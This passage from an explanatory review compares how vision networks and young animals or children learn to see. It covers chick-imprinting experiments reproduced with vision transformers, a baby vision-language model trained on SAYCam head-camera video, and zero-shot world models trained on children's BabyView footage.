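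The comparison is weakest on the question of what is innate. Xu and colleagues argue that a network has no inherited preference for faces, so any preference it develops without seeing them must come from experience of other things. But AlexNet's design, with layers of filters that slide across the image, produces some face-selective units before any training, which undermines this argument. The deprived AlexNet also cannot show what a monkey's brain would do without inherited structure, because it learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures and a monkey gets no labels. Xu and colleagues also point out that AlexNet lacks the feedback and sideways connections through which experience changes a real brain.

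A network's deficits are also easier to repair than a child's, because engineers can raise the learning rate, replace a layer or start again from random weights. With further training alone, Li and colleagues greatly improved a finished CLIP model's performance on strange distortions, and Daneshjou and colleagues closed a gap between skin tones. Those networks had already learned from sharp, varied pictures, so they probably had most of the filters they needed, which the blurred networks lacked. If that is why further training worked, a missing kind of object or style should usually be easier to add later than missing fine detail, but nobody has compared the two in the same network.

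Finally, an animal partly chooses what it sees. The monkeys raised without faces, for example, may have prolonged their own deprivation by continuing to look at hands. The networks in these experiments don't choose their images. When the researchers restored the sharp pictures, each network received all of them, as often as the schedule required. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the early images, but it leaves out one way a temporary deprivation can become permanent in an animal.

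## Networks trained on the experience of one chick or one child

Blurred photographs and image collections without faces are artificially narrow, but a young animal's ordinary experience is narrow too. A baby may spend most of its first year in a few rooms with the same few people and still learn to see well enough to cope with unfamiliar places. If a network trained on the same input also succeeds, that input is enough for at least one kind of artificial learner.

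### One object from birth

Newly hatched chicks suit this comparison because an experimenter can control everything they see from the start. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life. They need no training to show that they recognise the object, because they stay near it.

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) builds on an earlier experiment by co-author Justin Wood. He hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two screens for walls. For the first week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one that turned through a 60-degree range on a screen. In the second week, one screen showed this object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object.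 He recorded hundreds of trials per chick.

The chicks did well on the familiar range of angles and on all 11 new ranges. Wood had chosen objects for which changing the angle can alter the image more than changing the object. A chick that preferred whatever looked most like its stored images would therefore often have gone to the wrong screen.

### Networks in the same chamber

Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick around in it. A camera on the chick's head took ten small pictures a second. They collected 80,000 pictures, or just over two hours of experience, for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks. They then trained vision transformers on these pictures from random weights, without labels.

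The training relied on time. Pictures taken a fraction of a second apart usually show the same thing from slightly different positions, so the network learned to give them similar features. If s(t, k) is the similarity between the features of pictures t and k, the loss for picture t is

loss = −log { [e^(2s(t, t+1)) + e^(2s(t, t+2))] / Σ e^(2s(t, k)) }

where the sum covers all the other pictures in the batch. Suppose there are four others, of which two come directly after picture t. If all the similarities are 0, the loss is −log(2/4) = 0.69. If the network raises the similarity of the next two pictures to 1 and leaves the others at 0, the loss falls to 0.13. The loss also pushes apart pictures from different moments, even though they may show the same object, so it never directly teaches the network that all the views belong together.

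To test the networks, Pandey and colleagues froze them and trained a simple readout to tell Wood's two objects apart. After training on 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, the readout recognised the objects from the remaining range at least as well as the chicks did, whichever network it used. Networks with three, six or nine layers did about equally well, and a single-layer network did worse. Another kind of transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of the video, also matched the chicks.

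The chicks took a somewhat different test, though. They had no labels and the second object was new to them, while the readout learned from labelled pictures of both objects. The readout also learned from 11 ranges, so it didn't have to generalise far. Results from a harder test are better evidence. The networks still did about as well as the chicks when the readout learned from a single range and had to recognise the objects from the other 11. They also beat chance with a readout that learned without labels.

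The readout alone can't explain the scores, because untrained networks scored lowest and scores rose as the number of training pictures grew from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding pictures of the same object in the same chamber therefore helped, whereas quadrupling the number of coloured shapes barely helped the networks in Uselis and colleagues' experiment. The extra pictures probably helped because the virtual chick kept moving, so each one showed the object from a slightly new distance and direction.

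Learning from successive pictures was enough to solve the task, but it may not be necessary. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that convolutional networks can solve it by learning from single images. With the time-based loss, a convolutional network outperformed the main transformer by 7.3%. Pandey and colleagues suggest that its built-in assumptions about images gave it an advantage, though they say further experiments are needed to test this.

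Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more "data hungry" than newborn chicks. Their evidence supports this well for the variety of the data but less well for the amount. They estimate that a chick's visual system learns from about 430,000 images in its first day, if it takes in ten a second and sleeps half the time, or about 3 million in the week of rearing. The networks had only 80,000 different pictures but went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million. The researchers acknowledge that they can't match the number of images between animals and machines.

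The experiment also doesn't show that chicks learn as the networks did. A chick could hatch with some ability to recognise objects. But networks without that ability learned from the same narrow views, so the chicks' success doesn't prove that they needed it.

### Head-camera video from children

Researchers can't raise a child with a single object, so they record what children see. SAYCam contains 478 hours of video from head cameras that three babies wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained networks on head-camera video without labels. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model similar to CLIP on SAYCam to connect words with the things they refer to.

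In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative vision-language model from scratch on SAYCam, using about a million video frames and transcripts of what people said to the babies. They then gave it 113,000 practice questions made from the same videos and tested it on tasks adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standard tests for young children.

The model's training included some help that no baby gets. Parents often say things unrelated to what the baby is looking at, so the researchers used CLIP and a similar video model, both trained on web data, to select the frames and clips that matched the words. Without this selection, the baby model did much worse. GPT-4o also supplied many of the object labels for the practice questions.

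To see whether the model worked in unfamiliar places, Wang and colleagues built the same tests from Ego4D, a collection of head-camera video from adults. The table gives percent accuracy on eight of the tests.

| Task | Chance | SAYCam | Ego4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an object from its mirror image | 33.3 | 96.4 | 82.2 |
| Finding a matching object among others of its kind | 33.3 | 92.8 | 47.1 |
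| Remembering which pictures are new | 25.0 | 90.8 | 72.4 |
| Comparing two numbers of pasted objects | 50.0 | 99.7 | 92.5 |
| Comparing numbers of objects in ordinary frames | 50.0 | 60.5 | 50.9 |
| Counting up to 12 pasted objects | 8.3 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Saying which corner an object is in | 25.0 | 37.8 | 27.7 |
| Choosing the picture that matches a word | 25.0 | 32.4 | 23.4 |

The model's average across all the tests fell from 63.9% to 48.8%, where chance is 31.8%. (One passage of the paper gives the averages as 55.2% and 41.1%, but those figures don't match the averages of the individual scores.) The Ego4D tests weren't harder for people, with eleven adults averaging 93.0% on the SAYCam tests and 93.5% on the Ego4D ones.

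### Why the baby model did badly on adults' video

Wang and colleagues offer several explanations. Three babies in four homes recorded SAYCam, while 923 people at 74 sites recorded Ego4D. Objects fill 57% of the frame on average in SAYCam and 4% in Ego4D, whose frames also have more than six times as many pixels. Adults do things that babies never see, such as repairing a car or working in a laboratory. They also see from higher up, and the Ego4D videos have a wider field of view. The researchers think the difference in viewpoint would cause trouble even if both groups had filmed the same activities in the same places.

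Unfamiliar backgrounds are another possible cause. Every object in the Ego4D tests belonged to the vocabulary of the SAYCam tests, but the scene around it could contain many things that were missing from the model's training data. A baby model that has learned to find a glove at the end of an arm, for example, gets little help from an unfamiliar scene. The scores partly fit this explanation. The model's score fell 46 points on matching objects against their natural backgrounds, but only 5 to 18 points on the tests in the table that used cropped or pasted objects. On the other tests that used whole frames, its SAYCam scores were already so close to chance that they could not fall much further.

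These results do not separate the possible causes. Cropping the Ego4D frames until the objects were as large as those in SAYCam would test the effect of object size, and filming the babies' own homes from an adult's height would test the effect of viewpoint.

The practice questions, which all came from SAYCam, may also have been too narrow. Three other small models, which had no practice on SAYCam questions, scored slightly higher on Ego4D than on SAYCam. They had also learned from larger and probably more varied collections, so either difference could explain why their scores didn't fall. Giving one of those models the same practice and then testing it on Ego4D would show how much of the drop in score comes from the questions.

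Some evidence suggests that the practice mattered. The baby model could count up to 12 objects fairly well, but it did little better than guessing when asked how many objects, from one to four, appeared between two blank frames, a version of the task it had never practised. Both tests used the same kind of cut-outs from SAYCam, so unfamiliar places can't explain the failure.

### Predicting the next moment

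Earlier networks trained on children's video did much worse than similar networks trained on ImageNet. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, tried to reduce this gap by changing how the network learns. Their model, the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), is a vision transformer that receives two frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It sees the whole of the first frame and a random 10% of the second, and has to predict the rest of the second. Each frame consists of 1,024 small patches, so the model gets only about 102 patches of the second frame. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixels:

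loss = average of ‖f₂ − f̂₂‖²

Here f₂ is the real second frame and f̂₂ is the prediction. A hundred scattered patches are too few to show what a toy looks like, so the model has to take the toy's appearance from the first frame. But the patches are enough to show where things have moved. On 100 test videos, revealing 10% of the patches reduced the error by about 90% on the patches that stayed hidden. The model therefore learns to separate appearance from movement without labels for either.

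After training, Aw and colleagues get answers from the model by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions before and after:

- **Motion.** They add a white dot to a point in the first frame. The place where the predicted second frame changes most is where that point has moved.
- **Depth.** They use pictures taken at the same moment by two cameras side by side, and treat them as the two frames. A nearby point shifts more between the cameras than a distant one.
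- **Objects.** They move one patch of an object in the second frame and hold the corners of the picture fixed, so that the model doesn't take the change for a movement of the camera. Whatever moves along with the patch belongs to the same object.
- **Simple physics.** They reveal where a hand has moved and let the model predict what happens to the things it touches.

The model does all of these tasks zero-shot, but it needs procedures that people designed. Aw and colleagues suggest that similar procedures may have evolved in the brain, or that children may learn them.

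### Varied video and children's video

Aw and colleagues trained one version of ZWM on BabyView, 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, most of them under three. They trained another on about 7,000 hours of varied video from the internet and research collections. They also trained V-JEPA2, which predicts the features of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels, on BabyView. The table shows results for the larger ZWM, which has a billion weights, and for the best competing model trained on labelled data and given the same input.

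| Test | ZWM, varied video | ZWM, children's video | V-JEPA2, children's video | Best rival trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a moved point | 74.0% | 65.0% | 21.5% | 62.5% |
| Judging which of two points is further away | 96.1% | 89.3% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Outlining an object (overlap, at most 1) | 0.610 | 0.500 | 0.373 | 0.622 |
| Predicting the effect of a hand | 100% | 95% | 37% | – |

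ZWM scored 5 to 9 percentage points lower on the three tests scored in percent when it learned from the children's video in BabyView instead of the varied collection, but it still located points better than the best competing model trained with labels. Narrowness alone doesn't explain the drop, because the varied collection was also eight times as large. Aw and colleagues trained a third version on about 670 hours of varied YouTube clips, slightly less video than BabyView contains, and report that the child-trained model kept most of the performance of both versions trained on varied video.

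The depth scores are hard to compare because ZWM uses two pictures of each scene, while several of the models it matched or beat, including MiDaS (88.3%) and MonoDepth2 (94.2%), use only one. People scored 84.5% from a single picture. FoundationStereo, which got every answer right, also uses two. ZWM's depth score is in effect another motion score, since the model treats the second camera's view as a later frame and measures how far each point has shifted. The test also has only 103 pairs of points, so scores of 89.3% and 94.2% differ by five answers.

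The physics test is easy to pass because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to what happened than to the first frame. A model can therefore succeed by moving an object roughly the right way. A stricter measure showed that predictions were less accurate for objects that rest on others. V-JEPA2 doesn't produce pixels, so Aw and colleagues scored its features instead, which means its 37% isn't strictly comparable with ZWM's 95%. But V-JEPA2 scored 96% on the same measure after its usual training on varied video, so the change of data seems to have lowered its score much more than ZWM's.

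### The same video, different learning

V-JEPA2 isn't designed to report motion or depth, so Aw and colleagues took a patch in the first picture and looked for the patch in the second whose features matched it best. V-JEPA2's low scores on the other tests could therefore come from poor features or from this matching method. To help tell which, they applied the same method to the smaller version of ZWM. They also trained a version with 90% of both frames hidden. Every model in the next table learned from the same 868 hours.

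| Model | Readout | Motion | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM | Changed input | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| ZWM, both frames mostly hidden | Changed input | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.479 |
| ZWM | Matched features | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.417 |
| V-JEPA2 | Matched features | 21.5% | 68.0% | 0.373 |

Hiding most of the first frame lowered ZWM's depth score by 22 points, although the video and the model's design and size were unchanged. A poor score after training on children's video can therefore result from the training task rather than the video. The readout also affected the scores. For motion and depth, most of V-JEPA2's gap to ZWM remained when both used matched features, so V-JEPA2's features were probably worse for these tasks. For outlines, the readout accounted for more than half the gap. The comparison isn't exact, because ZWM divides a picture into smaller patches than V-JEPA2, which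 makes it easier to locate a point precisely.

Training on children's video sometimes improved a model. With matched features, V-JEPA2 did better after training on children's video than after its usual training, both on depth (68.0% against 46.6%) and on outlines (0.373 against 0.252). DINOv3, which learns from single images, also improved on depth, from 63.1% to 72.8%, and stayed level on outlines. Both models did slightly worse on motion.

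### One child's video

BabyView combines video from the homes of many children, so Aw and colleagues ran a stricter test by training ZWM on 132 hours from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. They report that this version performed about as well on most tasks as the one trained on all 34 children, although its video was shorter and less varied.

Another version was trained on the child's video only once, in the order the child had lived it, with clips shuffled only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Its results were similar too. The networks that Achille and colleagues first trained on blurred pictures never recovered, but here the early video was as sharp as the later video and contained the same kinds of movement.

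The tests used scenes from outside the child's home. The depth test used street scenes recorded from a car, and the others included computer-generated videos and pictures of robots handling objects. Unfamiliar places therefore did far less harm to ZWM than they appeared to do to the baby model that moved from SAYCam to Ego4D. This may be because the models had to learn different things. Whenever a child turns its head or pushes a toy, the video shows how near and distant points shift and which parts of a scene move together. These patterns are much the same in a kitchen and on a street. A single home can supply millions of examples of them, but perhaps only one example of a category such as cats.

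Aw and colleagues didn't test children on the same tasks, so nobody knows how closely ZWM's abilities match a child's. They also didn't test whether the model represents a hidden object as still existing, which would require a memory of more than two frames.

### Recognising and naming categories

ZWM can outline a cup but has no way to identify it as a cup. Aw and colleagues leave open how children learn named categories of objects, relationships and activities. Their paper reports category scores only for V-JEPA2. To check that its training on children's video had worked, they froze the model and trained a new readout on labelled examples. Its accuracy was 53.45% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 54.2% on a set of 400 human actions.

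These scores are far above chance, so the features learned from children's video contain a lot of information about categories that few children would see at home. But the readout was trained on labelled pictures of those categories. Also, without scores from a V-JEPA2 trained on varied video, it is unclear how much the narrow video lowered the scores.

Aw and colleagues measured how well each model's features predict the recorded responses of people's visual cortex to photographs. When V-JEPA2 learned from children's video instead of its usual collection, its predictions became 3.4% worse in the first visual area and 16.2% worse in the high-level areas of the pathway that supports object recognition. The larger ZWM's predictions became only 1.3% and 1.9% worse, though V-JEPA2 trained on its usual video still predicted the high-level areas best. These results are indirect evidence about category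 information, but if it suffers in the same way, narrow video harms it more in some models than in others.

Attaching words to categories may be harder still. Even on SAYCam's own images, the baby model trained on SAYCam chose the picture that matched a word only 32.4% of the time, where chance is 25%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model with much more training data, scored 71.7%. When Wang and colleagues replaced the parents' speech with GPT-4o captions describing the videos, the baby model's score rose only to 34.3%, so the main obstacle can't be that parents often talk about things other than what the video shows. Training a new readout on the model's image encoder would show whether the encoder can tell the objects apart, which would mean that the language model has failed to learn their names.
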